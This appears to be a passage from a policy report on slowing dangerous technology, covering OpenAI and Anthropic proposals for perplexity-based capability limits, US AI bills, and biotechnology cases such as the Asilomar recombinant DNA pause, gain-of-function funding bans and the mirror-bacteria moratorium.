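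OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

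Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but rejected perplexity as the basis for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial, error and reward, because this can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. On 8 December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the companies still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down. Until they agree on a measure, neither can show that the other has broken a limit.

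Amodei's proposals had a cold reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). But Congress was considering some of the same ideas. In July Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill was meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Amodei, however, wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

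By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is at least as long as the AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario lasts.

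## When slowing biotechnology is worth it

Altering a virus takes only an ordinary-looking laboratory, whereas training an advanced AI model takes a building full of rare chips. Thousands of laboratories can edit genes, and companies sell DNA made to order. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites research suggesting that the difficulty of the laboratory work, not access to materials, has been the main obstacle to biological weapons. He expects AI to make that work easier. A ban on biotechnology as a whole would therefore be very hard to enforce. It would also kill people, because the same tools produce vaccines, insulin and cancer drugs.

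But few biologists do anything that could start a pandemic, so governments may be able to stop particular experiments and leave the rest of the field alone. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in 1955. He thought useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs", and that any attempt would break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years of delay could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

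### What a year without science would cost

Clancy's argument that slower science helps small groups of attackers catch up with defenders is part of a larger calculation. He asks what would happen if the world paused all science for a year. He assumes that from about 2038, small groups will be able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. The pause would delay the start of this dangerous period by a year.

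But people would lose a year of discoveries. Clancy estimates that this would leave everyone in later generations about 0.25% poorer. World life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and he credits science with a little over half of that, so the pause would also shorten later lives by about two months. These losses would come slowly, because a discovery takes around 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person.

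He illustrates the tradeoff with a parent who cares about a child, born just as the danger begins, and a future grandchild. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each dangerous year. The pause spares the child one such year, and since a child who dies will never have children, it saves 2d lifetimes on average. But it costs the grandchild about 0.125% of a lifetime's well-being through lower income and 0.26% through a shorter life. The two sides balance when

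2d = 0.125% + 0.26%,

which makes d about 0.19% a year. Clancy's preferred full model, which counts everyone, gives 0.13%. That is about 10 million deaths a year, roughly the number that covid caused in 2021. If engineered diseases would kill fewer people than this, and could not end civilisation, the pause does more harm than good.

Clancy derived the yearly risks below from answers given in a forecasting tournament, where 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) exchanged arguments with 14 biosecurity experts.

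| Group | Extra chance of death a year | Chance of extinction a year | Value of the future above which a pause is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 1 in 4,375 | 95 years |

Both forecasts of deaths are far below 0.13%. Even on the experts' figures, a dollar spent on science does 48 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Without any new danger, that multiple would be 69.

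Counting the risk of extinction changes the result. The table's last column measures the value of the future that extinction would destroy, in years of the whole world's present well-being. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of these years. This is partly because Clancy discounts the future by 2% a year, so a benefit that arrives in 74 years keeps only 22% of its value. Multiplying 0.03 by 625,000 gives the column's 19,000 years. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for a few more centuries should therefore want science to continue if the superforecasters are right, and to pause if the experts are right.

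### Why the forecasters disagree

The experts' estimate of extinction risk was more than 140 times the superforecasters', even after the two groups had heard each other's arguments. Clancy prefers the lower estimate, partly because the forecasters who best predicted what others would say also tended to expect less danger. He also suspects that pessimistic people are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity this century at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. AI has no bearing on the risk of an asteroid impact, so this gap suggests that general pessimism may raise some people's estimates.

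His remaining evidence is weaker. In an earlier study, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. But if 2.75 had been the true average, there would still have been a 24% chance of one attack or none. Superforecasters have also earned their reputation on questions settled within a few years, which may be little guide to how well they can predict an event that has never happened.

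Clancy gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the discoveries attackers would need, in which case a pause would come too late. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is bad for the world.

He is reluctant to treat this as final, because a small chance of a very large loss could still decide the matter. A 6% chance that the experts' figure is right implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 70,000 a year. Against a benefit of 0.03 years, that risk would justify a pause for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,100 years of the present. However, where faster science produces defences, a pause would raise the risk, which could cancel the advantage.

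These figures describe average science. Clancy mentions a possible exception, gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Suppose one line of experiments provides 0.1% of the benefits of science but 10% of the extinction risk. The thresholds in the table then fall a hundredfold, to 190 years for the superforecasters and about one year for the experts. People who disagree completely about pausing science could agree to stop those experiments, if someone can write a rule that covers them and little else.

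### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off a few kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have followed it.

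In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines.

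Some scientists thought these precautions were excessive. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 request but argued at Asilomar for lifting the pause. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that the guidelines would become law. They were probably right that the danger was overstated, since nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years. But the scientists of 1974 didn't know that, and finding out didn't delay the field much. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and patients could buy it from 1982.

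Only part of what Lederberg feared happened. The guidelines never became a general law, but they have lasted half a century, and NIH (2026) still makes them a condition of its grants. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

Asilomar was also an easy case. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people calling for restraint were the ones who wanted to do them. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so they avoided asking what to do about someone who wants to cause harm.

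### Restrictions on virus research

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of this kind of research hope it will show which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, so that vaccines can be ready. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape and cause a pandemic.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which meant an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied that an accident of this kind would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on records of infections in similar laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied together the protection he expected from each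 of his extra precautions. The accident records deserve more weight because Fouchier's method assumes that precautions fail independently, and a careless or badly trained worker can defeat several at once.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The moratorium, widely called a pause, had no end date and did not bind private funders. It stopped 21 projects, and researchers complained that some of them were needed to prepare for outbreaks. NIH later let ten continue. In December 2017 the government lifted the moratorium and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time.

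President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025. The definition NIH used covered work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent more harmful or more transmissible (reproduced in University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). It no longer singled out three groups of viruses. On behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested in July 2025 that NIH had suspended dozens of grants. Some paid for standard tuberculosis experiments that scientists had done safely for more than 40 years.

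Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If a treatment would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a suspension that delayed it by one month would lead to about 10,000 deaths. That is comparable to the lower part of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a far more dangerous kind of work, so it matters a great deal which work a ban covers.

Other critics feared that the government would do too little. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH, told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason for missing its deadline to issue permanent rules. The rules arrived more than a year after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, defined as work that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible virus or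 one that resists treatment, and could seriously harm society. Work that might produce such an outcome can go ahead if an independent board finds that it doesn't meet that definition.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal research money for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work isn't covered. Institutions with no federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy, since banning privately funded experiments would need a new law. Designing an organism on a computer is also mostly exempt.

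In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. ASM (2026) objected that the definitions are broad, the line between the two classes is ambiguous and the penalties are high. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

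Vague rules do more harm when penalties are high, because a university that could lose all its federal biology funding over one misjudged project has good reason to cancel any project that might break them. The independent board could reduce this problem by publishing clear decisions quickly. The policy gave the government until mid-October to set up the board and until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both are in place.

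### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, as Think Global Health explains. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect one.

In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause disease in people, animals and plants, and called on everyone not to create them. A 300-page technical report set out the evidence. Kate Adamala, a biologist in the group, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. The group did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Science Focus notes that these molecules seem to last longer in the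 body than ordinary ones, which could make them useful as drugs.

An immunologist named Perrin told AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, that the report says too little about how well immune systems might respond and how many existing drugs might work. This objection is important because the whole case depends on how much harm the bacteria would do. But drugs would protect mainly people and farm animals, since nobody could treat every forest and wild animal.

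Another scientist told *Chemistry World* that he supported caution but did not think anyone could build a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. If he is right, the warning is premature, but following it means giving up almost nothing. Projects are also easier to abandon before careers and companies depend on them. Meanwhile, *Science Focus* reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes.

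By then the warning had led to a series of meetings, including a National Academies workshop whose proceedings are called *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In June, Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) found some scientists still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. The following month, a new American policy gave them part of what they wanted. A footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't pay for it. The rule doesn't cover work funded privately or by other governments.

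| Attempt | Scope | Enforcement | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few kinds of experiment | Voluntary, then a condition of funding | Seven months for most work | Work resumed with precautions |
| Virus research, 2014 | Three groups of viruses | Federal funding only | Three years | 21 projects stopped, ten later exempted |
| Virus research, 2025 | Any infectious agent made more dangerous | Federal funding, with heavier penalties from 2026 | Still in force | Dozens of grants suspended, some for routine work |
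| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | One kind of organism | Voluntary, plus American funding rules from 2026 | No end date | No known attempt to finish one |

The narrower rules did less damage to ordinary research. None of the four has been tested against a determined private laboratory or a hostile government. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme suggests that a government could break such rules without being noticed.

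### Faster defences instead

Governments could put the same effort into defences, which would also protect people from natural epidemics. Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner is 32 times smaller. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that it may become possible to detect even mirror life. However, finding a mirror bacterium in the soil would not remove it.

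Good masks and cleaner indoor air work against any airborne germ, including one that nobody has identified. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks and air filters prevent 70% of those infections, each infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. But the masks have to be in warehouses before the outbreak starts, and people have to wear them.

Companies that make DNA can also check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. By July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's guidance to its researchers, anyone with NIH funding must buy DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. By October 2027, the same will apply to buying machines that make DNA. The rule gives suppliers a reason to screen, but an attacker without a federal grant can still look for a supplier that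 doesn't.

Screening is therefore most useful against amateurs. It does not prevent an accident in a respected laboratory, whose orders would pass every check. Stopping an experiment prevents such an accident and keeps the results from being published, but it does not stop an attacker who already knows enough to work without them.

Clancy is hopeful that scientists would build defences quickly once a threat became obvious. American funding for research on infectious diseases jumped in response to AIDS and again over fears of bioterrorism, and about 5% of all new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned covid. The tournament's forecasters also thought an engineered pandemic that humanity survives was much more likely than one that wipes it out. But learning this way requires a disaster to happen first, and it fails if humanity doesn't survive that disaster.

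Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than prohibit research that helps detect and treat disease. He is right about most work with germs, because it contributes to defences against disease. His argument is weaker for an experiment that creates a danger nature might never have produced, when researchers could study the same question with a harmless version of the virus.

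### Conditions for a narrow stop

A narrow stop is better than relying on defences when most of these conditions hold:

- A single escape could do enormous harm, and no adequate defence is likely to be ready in time.
- The experiments contribute little to medicine, or safer methods can answer the same questions.
- A reviewer can tell from a short description whether a project is covered.
- Few groups are able to do the work, and nobody has yet published the crucial steps.

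Mirror bacteria meet all four conditions, so a moratorium on creating them is unusually worthwhile. If later research showed that ordinary immune systems could cope with them, scientists could lift the moratorium and would have lost little.

Experiments that make flu viruses more contagious meet the first condition. Fouchier's supporters and critics have argued since 2011 about whether they meet the second. They can no longer fully meet the fourth, because both ferret studies were published in 2012. Stopping the experiments can still prevent accidents and further discoveries. The best rule would list the few experiments it forbids, apply to private laboratories too, and fund safer ways of studying the same viruses.

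The tuberculosis experiments fall far short of the second condition, and the 2025 suspension covered them only because its definition was too broad. Better laboratories and training would save more lives than a ban on such work. Heritable genome editing fails the first condition because editing a child's genome can't start an epidemic. The reasons for restricting it must therefore be based on the interests of the child and of later generations.
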